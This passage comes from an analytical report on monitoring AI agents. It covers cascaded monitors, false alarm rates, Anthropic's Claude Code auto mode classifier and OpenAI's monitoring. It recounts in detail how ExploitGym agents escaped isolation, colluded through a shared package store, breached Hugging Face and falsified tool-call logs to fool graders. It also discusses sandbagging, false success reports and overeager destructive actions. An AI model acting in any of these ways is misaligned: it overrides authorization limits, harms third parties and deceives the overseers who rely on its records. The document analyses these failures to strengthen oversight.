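This multiplication assumes that the two monitors make independent mistakes. The cascade will do worse than calculated if an innocent explanation in the actions misleads the screen and the same explanation in the reasoning misleads the other monitor. The example also assumes that every token costs the same, although a small screening model would cost less per token than a strong reasoning monitor.

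### What the screen cannot see

Now suppose five of the ten harmful runs, perhaps cases of sandbagging, leave no sign in their actions or answers. The screen flags these five at the same 12 percent rate as runs in general.

| Harmful runs caught per day | Random full reading | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| All ten show signs in their actions | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| Only five show signs: total caught | 2.7 | 4.1 |
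| Caught among the five with signs | 1.35 | 3.6 |
| Caught among the five without signs | 1.35 | 0.54 |

The cascade still catches more harmful runs in total than random reading does, and would do so until about 74 percent of harmful runs left no sign. But it catches fewer of the hidden five, because it reads the reasoning of only 12 percent of runs instead of 30 percent. A better reasoning monitor would barely help, because the cascade sends it so few of the hidden runs. Even a perfect monitor would catch only 0.6 of the five.

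A cascade therefore misses whatever its screen misses. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, could detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 14 percent of attacks in short prompts but 99 percent of those in very long ones, where harmless text diluted the signal. It flagged 0.9 percent of the long attacks, compared with 0.5 percent of ordinary long prompts. A stronger model that read only what this probe flagged would have seen almost none of the long attacks. A different probe, which scored short stretches of the prompt and used the highest score, missed about 3 percent of the long attacks.

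One remedy is to read the reasoning of some randomly chosen runs, whether or not the screen flagged them. This mainly helps the operator estimate how much the screen is missing. It doesn't necessarily catch more of the hidden runs. In the example, the screen rates those runs as average, so 100 of its false alarms are as likely to include one as 100 runs chosen at random.

Suppose the operator tightens the screen so that it flags 750 runs a day instead of 1,200, and has the reasoning monitor read 500 unflagged runs at random. If the stricter screen flags 70 percent of the visibly harmful runs instead of 80 percent, the cascade catches about 3.8 harmful runs a day instead of 4.1. But the random sample also finds about two harmful runs a week that the screen passed. Each sampled run represents 18.5 unflagged ones, and the monitor misses a tenth of the harmful runs it reads, so finding two suggests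 that the screen passes about 40 harmful runs a week. An operator with only the cascade would have no evidence of these. An estimate based on two runs is very rough, but it improves over the months, and the runs found show what kind of harmful run the screen misses.

Random reading catches more than the cascade when harmful runs look cleaner than average. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied customer-service agents that claimed success after failing at their task. Language-model judges rated these runs as more likely to be complete than runs where the agent admitted failure, apparently because the false reports ended confidently. A screen with this weakness would flag the honest agents instead of those making false claims. If the screen in the example flagged only 1 percent of the five hidden runs, the cascade would catch one about every three weeks, while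 a random sample of 5 percent of runs would catch one every four or five days. An agent that had learned what the screen flags might produce clean-looking runs on purpose.

### Cascades that researchers have measured

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for a cascade in real use in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The cascade guards chats against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it is not a test of monitoring agents' reasoning. The researchers started with a single classifier that read every exchange, then put a model about a third the size of their main classifier in front of it. The smaller model read everything and passed on about 10 percent of exchanges.

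A flag from the small model only triggered a second check, so the model could raise many false alarms without inconveniencing users. Cunningham and colleagues set its flagging threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks in their own test collections.

The small model still accounted for about 77 percent of the cascade's cost, because it read everything at a third of the larger model's price, while the larger model read only a tenth. The screen also uses most of the tokens in the worked example, 100 million of 148 million, so a cheaper screen would save more than a cheaper reasoning monitor.

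For the final version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small model with a probe on Claude's activations. Claude computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combined the two scores.

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
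| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then larger classifier | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Cascading produced only some of the savings. The small-model cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single classifier, and an updated version of the larger classifier accounted for a threefold reduction by itself. Testers found two weaknesses in the single classifier, five in the small-model cascade and one in the final system. These small counts are thin evidence that the final system is stronger than the others, but there is much better evidence that it is far cheaper without being obviously weaker.

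Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's errors overlapped less with the larger classifier's errors than the small model's errors did. In a cascade, a second monitor adds most when it is wrong about different cases from the first. An action screen and a reasoning monitor might complement each other in the same way, though these experiments did not test that.

In Google DeepMind's cascade, the probe instead flags or clears the cases it is confident about and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. Kramár and colleagues report that a system of this kind had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges were wide and mostly overlapped. Beyond a certain point, passing more cases to the language model increased the error. This arrangement saves the most tokens, but no second monitor checks the probe's confident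 mistakes.

A screen need not use a neural network. One of Advani's detectors counts words and word pairs in a transcript and takes about a millisecond. The results show how quickly the value of further flags falls:

| Share of runs flagged | False claims of success caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

These figures imply that 72 percent of the runs in the most suspicious 5 percent were real cases. The share fell to about 28 percent in the next 5 percent of runs and about 12 percent in the 10 percent after that. An operator should keep lowering the cut-off until reading the next batch would prevent less harm per token than spending the money another way.

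Advani also reports that the best language-model judge caught only 13 percent of false successes when it flagged 10 percent of runs. Comparing this figure with the detector's is unfair because false successes were much more common in the judge's test. The published rates imply that they made up about 45 percent of runs in that test and about 7 percent in the detector's. Even a perfect monitor that flagged 10 percent of runs in the judge's test could have caught only about 22 percent of the false successes. The AUROC scores are fairer evidence, and the detector still leads, with 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks against at most 0.64 for the judges. However, its score fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. A similar detector recovered to about 0.8 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain.

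Saving money on the screen can also mean catching fewer harmful runs. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in a model's mathematical reasoning. With false alarms limited to about 30 percent, a separate verifier model caught more than 90 percent of wrong solutions. Using the model's own confidence in each word, which is free, caught about half. In the worked example, a free screen that flagged 30 percent of runs, including half of the harmful ones, would leave enough money to read the reasoning in every flagged run. But the cascade would catch only 4.5 harmful runs, instead of 7.2 with the paid screen.

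### How false alarms add up

A false alarm rate means little until an operator knows what it counts. A monitor might check each action, each request or each complete run, but reviewers and users feel the total. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the calculation for a harmless task with *n* independent checks, each with a false alarm rate of *p*:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

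If a monitor has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm on each check, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23 percent after five checks, 40 percent after ten and 64 percent after twenty. For an agent that makes 200 tool calls, a false alarm is almost certain. To keep the chance at 2 percent for the whole run, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about one check in 10,000.

Checks on the same run are correlated, because a run that looks odd once tends to look odd again. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a study of agents leaking information, a nominal 5 percent flag rate per call would have put at least one flag in about 69 percent of episodes if the flags had been independent, but the actual figure was 59 percent. This clustering means slightly fewer interrupted runs, but an operator who wants to limit that number still has to set the threshold by run.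 Of the calls that the study's probe flagged, 24 percent were real leaks.

A monitor can rank runs well and still miss the cases it should catch when the threshold is set to keep false alarms manageable. Gao tested a probe that predicted whether an agent would obey a planted instruction it had just read in a tool result. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5 percent of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases where the agent obeyed. Gao treats this result as provisional because the plan called for at least 40 such cases. AUROC can be high despite such a failure because it averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would produce more false alarms than reviewers could handle.

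A monitor's false alarm rate can also rise on new cases. Two of Gao's other monitors, set to a 10 percent limit, raised false alarms in 19 and 20 percent of new cases. Even if the rate stays stable, an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless runs to set a threshold with 95 percent confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 5 percent. A 2 percent limit, as in the worked example, requires at least 149. Meeting these minimums does not guarantee that the threshold will catch anything.

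A monitor can look practical when it isn't if researchers assume that misconduct is more common than it is. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can foresee unethical actions, counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25 percent of bad cases and at least 70 percent of its flags are correct. It assumes that 8 percent of cases are bad. A monitor that just met both conditions would wrongly flag about 2.8 percent of harmless cases. If only one run in 1,000 were harmful, as in the worked example, fewer than 3 percent of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

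General-purpose models can be poor screens for the same reason. In *AgentForesight* (2026), models monitored teams of agents for early signs of failure. GPT-4.1 flagged 86 percent of the safe runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagged 43 percent, and a small model trained for the task flagged 2.4 percent. If the screen in the worked example flagged 43 percent of runs, reading the reasoning from those runs would take about 172 million tokens, more than the whole budget.

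Human reviewers add another limit, because they may get worse as their workload grows. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a person who approves or rejects a coding agent's actions. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first 25 cases, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to 20 percent. When the reviewer was sent every action, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through. Sending only the riskiest 64 percent of actions lowered that share to 42 percent, even though the remaining actions went unreviewed.

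Turan says that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and that no people took part, so the percentages are not a guide to staffing. The underlying argument is still reasonable. If reviewers tire, an unnecessary case takes ten minutes of their time and also makes them more likely to make a mistake on a later case.

### Severity

The worked example treats all harmful runs as equal, but an agent that deletes a customer database does more damage than one that skips a test. Turan assigns a penalty to each type of error a guard can make: 50 for allowing an action it should have blocked, 5 for allowing one that needed a person's approval, and 1 for stopping a safe action. With these penalties, a possibly catastrophic action is worth stopping if the chance that it should be blocked is more than 2 percent. For an action that at worst needed approval, the chance that it did would have to exceed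 about 17 percent. The same suspicion score can therefore justify stopping a deletion but not a software installation.

When Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind set their thresholds, they gave the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. These weights seem to imply the opposite priority to Turan's because they apply to rates, while Turan's apply to single actions. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, there would be 999 harmless prompts for each attack, and the Google DeepMind weights would imply that one missed attack is about 100 times as bad as one false alarm. An operator who copies weights from a paper needs to check which kind they are, or the threshold could be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

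People also disagree about what is severe. Turan had a language model label 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer labeled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe. Real reviewers may agree more or less than this, but someone has to settle such differences before a monitor can prioritize severe cases.

### Timing

An alarm is worth less once the harm has begun. Pramod and colleagues count an alarm as successful only if it comes within a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the main harm. In one transcript, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to an attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would have stopped the work before there was any evidence, and one at message 71 would have come after the passwords were sent.

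When a user had split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests, the median window was ten messages, which might give a fast reviewer time to step in. When the harmful instruction came from a tool result, the median was two messages, so a monitor would have to check almost every action before the agent carried it out. Monitors that judged the agent's actions had AUROC scores of 0.95 for the split requests and 0.99 for the planted instructions, but these scores don't measure timing. For the split requests, every monitor was poor at raising its first alarm within the window.

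Monitors are also less accurate when they check before an action, because they have less to read. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) tested whether monitors could warn that an agent in a group was about to break a rule. Before the action, 72 percent of GPT-6 Astra's warnings and 74 percent of Gemini 4 Argon's were correct. For monitors that could read the logged action, the figure was about 100 percent. For an alarm designed specifically for such groups, the figure before the action was 98 percent, so early checks need not be much less accurate.

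Waiting for more evidence can catch more harm, but it delays the alarm. Schirmer and colleagues compared a simple rule, which raises an alarm as soon as one score crosses a threshold, with a more elaborate method that weighs the history of scores. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a news summary of the study, reports that on one set of harmful conversations, the simple rule caught 32 percent, on average about a quarter of the way through. The elaborate method caught 54 percent, but more than halfway through. The simple rule could be better for irreversible harms, and the elaborate one for harms that build up slowly.

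Checking actions before they happen is therefore most worthwhile when the actions are irreversible. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 runs in the worked example include one irreversible action, such as a large payment, and that two of the ten harmful runs are among them. Having the strong monitor read everything up to that action would take at most 25 million tokens and stop 1.8 harmful runs in time. That is more harmful runs per token than the cascade catches, and these are probably the worst ones. The checks would also cause about ten false alarms a day, and each would keep an agent waiting for an answer. The remaining 125 million tokens would be enough to screen the actions of the other 9,500 runs and read the reasoning of 750 of them.

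A monitor can review most reasoning after the run, because an overnight delay often makes little difference to what an operator can do about sandbagging or cut corners. The exception is the reasoning just before an irreversible action, which needs review before the action is taken and may be only a few sentences long.

### Which parts of a run to read

An operator can also save tokens by reading only part of each run. Zhang, Xu and colleagues examined this for teams of agents in *AgentSoV* (October 2026). They borrowed a method from manufacturing, where engineers model how a flaw at one station spreads down the line and decide where to put a limited number of sensors.

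AgentSoV divides a run into stages, such as retrieving facts, analysing them and writing the answer. It turns the output of each stage into a few numbers and learns from fault-free runs how these normally affect later stages. When a run fails, it picks the stage where a disturbance would best explain all the later deviations. If it can observe only a limited number of stages, it chooses the set that best distinguishes the possible sources of failure, which means avoiding stages that reveal the same thing.

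Suppose one agent looks up facts on the web and another uses them to write an answer. If the answer is wrong, reading it may not reveal which agent made the mistake. Reading the retrieved facts as well would show which one did, while reading another summary of the answer would add almost nothing.

Zhang and colleagues found that the amount they could leave unobserved depended on the system. On Magentic-One, where a central agent directs several specialists, observing 10 percent of the stages worked as well as observing all of them. On BFCL, a set of tool-calling runs in which each step builds on the last, observing more improved accuracy. In a third collection, hiding the outputs of two of the five agents improved the results, because those outputs obscured signs of the fault. Arike and colleagues likewise found that monitors often did better when they read less.

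These results apply only indirectly to monitoring for misconduct, because AgentSoV looks for the source of a failure in a run, and most of the failures were ordinary mistakes. Its accuracy with full observation was also not very high, so matching it with a tenth of the stages is a modest achievement. On Magentic-One, AgentSoV with full observation identified the exact step in 39 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent for random guessing, and there were only 54 failed runs to test it on.

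The method does address a weakness of cascades, though. Zhang and colleagues point out that a system that looks closer only when something seems suspicious can overlook a failure that appears harmless at each step while its effects spread. In AgentSoV, the observation points are set in advance, based on what they can reveal about the rest of the run. An operator could apply the same idea to reasoning, actions and answers by hiding each in turn from a monitor on runs with known problems. If detection barely changes when one is hidden, the tokens used to read it would probably be more useful elsewhere.

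## How do companies divide monitoring today?

Anthropic ran a test of this kind while building auto mode, a setting of its coding agent Claude Code in which a classifier approves or blocks actions so that the user doesn't have to. It tried giving the classifier different parts of the record and decided to withhold everything the agent writes in its own words. But OpenAI's monitors for its internal agents read the reasoning. Both choices are defensible because the two systems serve different purposes.

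### Anthropic's check before the action

Claude Code used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and over time some stopped paying close attention. Auto mode sorts actions into three groups:

- Tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, run without a check, as do specific actions that the user has allowed in advance.
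- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control.
- Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the folder and most other actions go to the classifier before the agent can carry them out.

Auto mode is meant to prevent damage, not to catch dishonest work. It would let the special case for one date in the earlier example through unchecked, because that is an ordinary edit inside the project.

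The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it, uses the same model in two stages. In the first stage, the model answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block if in doubt. If it blocks, it reads the same text again and reasons before making a final decision. In both stages, it reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes Claude's own messages, its descriptions of its tool calls, and the tools' results.

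The agent's messages are left out of the classifier's input because they might lead it to a bad decision. An agent could write "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", and the classifier might treat that as true. Tool results are left out because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. A separate probe scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if something looks like an attempt to take control of the agent.

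Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it could read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on real cases of Claude overstepping its instructions. When it could read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons. Because it added the messages and the tool results together, the test cannot show how much of the drop in performance came from the messages.

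Withholding tool results removes evidence the classifier may need. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

The error rates show what the second stage gains and loses:

| Test | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
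| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an attempt by the agent to help that goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case, a user asked for a clean-up of old branches (separate lines of work on the code), and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server. Judging by the figures, the second stage clears about 95 percent of the false alarms, but also lets through about 11 percent of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. Because the test included only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent.

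In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, "Clean up the PR" does not give permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Ben-Levi and colleagues found that monitors often excuse harm after detecting it. Removing the agent's justifications did not prevent this, because the classifier used the user's messages to justify the harm instead.

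After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system brings in the user, or ends the session if no user is present. A false alarm therefore usually leads to only one retry. That makes the 0.4 percent false-alarm rate tolerable, even though a session with 200 calls would have about a 55 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

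### Is the classifier better than a person?

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task without knowing what the study was measuring. In each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89 percent of them.

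Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This is some evidence that people show the kind of decline Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer had to assume. But the testers were working on somebody else's project with nothing of their own to lose, so real users might be more careful.

A comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

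Anthropic also reports that about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It might be, but false alarms could produce the same figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session with just 26 calls would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

To improve the classifier, Anthropic gave it more facts about the user's systems rather than more of the agent's own account. These facts include whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. After such changes, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12 to 7 percent. Notes from ordinary software similarly helped Ben-Levi and colleagues' monitors. A direct check of a repository's settings does not depend on what the agent writes, so it can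 catch an agent that wrongly describes the repository as private.

### OpenAI's review of reasoning and actions

OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents mainly to find out whether its models are misaligned. The monitoring raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of runs, or fewer than one per 10,000 runs. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that many of these came from staff deliberately testing the system, and that OpenAI's safety oversight and security teams reviewed them. No real run reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

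The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported as a problem. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so the result reveals little about subtle misconduct that both they and the monitor missed.

Until July 2026, OpenAI concentrated this monitoring on coding work and largely left out research, including training runs and tests. According to its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems, the monitors now cover reinforcement learning training and tests of its most advanced models. OpenAI aims to cover every workload where a model has tools. The monitors examine the available reasoning, the tool actions and the sequence of activity for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and similar behaviour.

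OpenAI has made its response rules stricter. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers.

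OpenAI also checks some actions before they run. Its coding product Codex offers an "auto-review" mode, in which another model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks a risky call or asks the user about it.

| System | What the monitor examines | When | Reported traffic | What follows an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | User's messages, tool calls, facts about the user's systems | Before the action | Default on several plans, no total given | Agent tries another way, user steps in after repeated blocks |
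| Codex auto-review | Tool calls that need elevated permissions | Before the action | No total given | Monitor blocks the action or asks the user |
| OpenAI's internal coding agents | Reasoning and actions | After the work | Tens of millions of runs in five months | Staff review the case |
| OpenAI's training and test runs, since the incident | Reasoning and actions | Soon enough to stop a run | Expanding towards every run with tools | Staff investigate and pause the run if in doubt |

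### Why sensible designers disagree

Auto mode's classifier decides whether the user authorised an action. The best evidence is what the user asked for and what the command would do. The agent's reasoning adds little, because an overeager agent is trying to help. Anthropic points out that such behaviour involves no hostile reasoning for a monitor to find, so the classifier would be reading the agent's own arguments for the action.

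A monitor for deception or cheating needs the agent's words more, because the actions alone may look innocent, as METR's tests with hidden reasoning showed.

How much a monitor can do also depends on when it runs. A classifier that delays every command has to be quick, and a short record helps. Anthropic suspects that its classifier did better without the agent's messages partly because the shorter transcript was easier to read. A monitor that reviews finished work has time for methods such as extract-and-evaluate, which make it less likely to be swayed by the agent's excuses.

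Anthropic calls the two approaches complementary. Rules about actions can catch a model that hides its aims, and a model's reasoning may reveal harmful aims even when its actions look harmless. An operator with access to both records can therefore withhold the agent's words from the monitor that approves actions and show them to a second monitor that reviews the run. This protects against persuasion only if the agent's explanation cannot lead the second monitor to overrule a block.

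### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet.

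The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. They found they could leave messages for each other in Artifactory, a shared store from which they were allowed to install software. They later used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

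The reasoning was often explicit. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Others recognised that the attack was outside their task but continued because their task was impossible and other agents were attacking too. METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human about such behaviour, but none that tried to do so.

The reasoning also showed a motive that would have been unclear from the actions alone. Agents had already worked out how to calculate the secret strings, but they believed that a model would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answer the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a check. METR concluded that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face more to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it, than to steal answers.

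Because of this belief, many agents tried to falsify the record of their actions. METR found falsified tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, and all of them appeared to be small experiments. It did not see agents show a comparable interest in disguising their reasoning. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors read. OpenAI says this in a discussion of training, so it may be referring to different runs or different logs. Even so, METR's finding is a good reason to record tool calls somewhere the agent cannot reach.

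OpenAI's first warnings came weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted only a few days. This timeline comes mainly from OpenAI's report, with times in UTC:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an OpenAI team notices the message board and forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
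| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have gained administrator access to Artifactory. OpenAI takes it offline. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume with a rebuilt Artifactory. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents run code in an outside customer's workload on Modal, a cloud computing service. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses internal data to an agent. |
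| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An OpenAI security tool raises an alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. |

### Would a reasoning monitor have prevented it?

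OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Researchers, including Yan and colleagues in their paper on OwlSight, already cite this claim as evidence for reasoning monitoring. But METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the investigation's scope.

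The timing is plausible. If the breach began at 04:38 on 11 July, the page had to come before 04:38 on 10 July. By then the agents had been back on the internet for more than two days and had discussed their plans at length. A monitor did not have to infer much from their reasoning, in which they celebrated finding a secret message board.

But an alert at that deadline would have come about 20 hours after the agents first ran code in the Modal customer's workload. OpenAI doesn't give the exact time of the hypothetical alert or say which activity would have triggered it. An alert "more than a day before" the breach at Hugging Face could still have been too late for another organisation.

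Hindsight is a more serious problem. OpenAI revised its monitoring after the incident and acknowledges that hindsight made this kind of behaviour easier to recognise in its retrospective reviews. It does not say whether the monitor behind the claim was developed using records of the incident. If it was, the result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a new incident. A fairer test would use the monitor's instructions and threshold from before July, or try the current monitor on a different incident.

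OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, which makes the claim hard to judge. METR reports that the ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, a monitor that wrongly paged staff over 1 percent of them would send 200 false alerts, each of which could force a pause. At 0.1 percent, it would send 20. Keeping false alarms low is also unusually hard in hacking tests, because an agent doing what it should will still write about breaking into software.

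Even correct alarms could overwhelm the responders. OpenAI says that all current frontier models sometimes cheat on their tasks, mostly by looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of code. A useful monitor would have to rank an escape from the test environment well above a search for answers. The severity levels are meant to do this, but OpenAI has not published results showing how well they work.

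METR's own experience shows how hard it is to read such records with AI. Its investigators spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits using GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse transcripts that were often many millions of tokens long. The analysis agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description. An analysis agent suggested that this was less worrying because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

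These failures show that even explicit reasoning can mislead a capable model, especially one from the same family as the agents it is judging. They don't refute OpenAI's claim, because raising one alarm is easier than reconstructing a week of activity by 1,200 agents.

It is hard to know whether anyone would have acted on a warning. On 27 June, responders knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network, but the test continued. On 5 July they found that agents had administrator access, yet hacking tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise the significance of the communication between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs.

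The responders in June might still have decided differently if they had read, in an alert from the reasoning, that the agents knew their activity was outside the task. They saw suspicious network activity by agents in a hacking test, which is easy to explain away. The new rule also helps, because staff must now show that an alarm is false before continuing, and the responders could not have done so in June. But the rule would have helped just as much with the alerts that OpenAI did receive from tools that don't read reasoning.

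Reading actions might also have been enough to detect the attack. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran Codex's auto-review system on some of the runs, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI has not published a comparison of how soon the two monitors raise an alarm on the same runs and how many false alarms each raises. The incident is strong evidence for monitoring research runs as closely as coding work, but without that comparison it is only modest evidence that the monitor has to read reasoning.

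### When the buyer cannot read the reasoning

An organisation that reads its action logs can be better protected than one that stores reasoning nobody reads. Hugging Face had no access to the agents' reasoning. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 recorded actions over a weekend. The company used this kind of evidence to discover the attack and shut the agents out a week before OpenAI, which had the reasoning, understood that its own models were responsible.

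The same applies to a company that rents an agent and gets only summaries of its reasoning, or nothing. It controls the systems in which the agent works, so it can log:

- the user's request and any later approval
- every tool call, with its inputs and its result
- the account and permissions that the agent used
- the files, records or payments that changed
- the final answer

Its own software should write this log, outside any environment the agent can alter. The falsified tool calls in METR's transcripts show why a record kept inside the agent's workspace is not good enough.

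The next step is to check whole sequences of actions, a lesson the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, draws from the Hugging Face incident. Installing a package, looking up a credential and sending a request to an outside server can each be routine, but together they may be theft.

Suppose a bank uses an agent to pay suppliers. Changing a supplier's account number and paying an invoice are each normal tasks. If the agent does both in one run, a simple program can hold the payment until someone confirms the new number with the supplier. This check needs no reasoning trace and gives the same result however convincingly the agent explains the change.

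The bank can also compare the final answer with the log. If the agent reports that it checked all 40 invoices, the log should contain 40 matching lookups. A program can count them, and a language model can check claims that are harder to match. Yang and colleagues' study of false work reports suggests that this would find many problems, most of them probably honest mistakes.

Anthropic's auto mode is a useful example of how to approve actions before they run, because its classifier does not need the agent's reasoning. A customer could build a similar check with a model from another developer, using only user messages and tool calls. Claude Code users can adjust Anthropic's check by listing the repositories, storage and web domains that their organisation trusts, as Anthropic's configuration guide explains. They can also write rules that block an action or require approval before the classifier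 considers it.

Staff approval is a poor substitute for such rules if people have to approve everything. The testers who let through most of the dangerous commands were reviewing one request at a time and could see each command. A company would do better to save human approval for a few irreversible actions and to restrict what the agent can do. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions and strict limits on outside connections, which reduce the damage from a bad action whether or not a monitor notices it.

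The buyer cannot easily detect an agent that deliberately does its work badly. If the bank's agent deliberately overlooks a fraudulent invoice, the log shows the same lookup and payment as it would for an honest mistake. The bank can mix in some invoices whose correct treatment it already knows and measure how often the agent gets them wrong. This would reveal poor work but not the reason for it. An agent that recognised the planted invoices might also take more care with them.

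A buyer also can't assume that the provider is reading the full reasoning trace on its behalf. The workloads OpenAI lists in its expanded programme are its own training runs, tests and internal coding work. A buyer can ask its provider whether a monitor reads the reasoning behind its agents' actions, what would trigger an alarm, and how soon the provider would tell the buyer about one.

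## What happens when models adapt to the channel that is watched?

Reading a model's reasoning can make that reasoning less reliable as evidence. If a developer rewards a model during training for looking harmless to a monitor, the reasoning can change even if the model does not know that the monitor exists. In deployment, a model may behave differently because it expects someone to read a particular channel.

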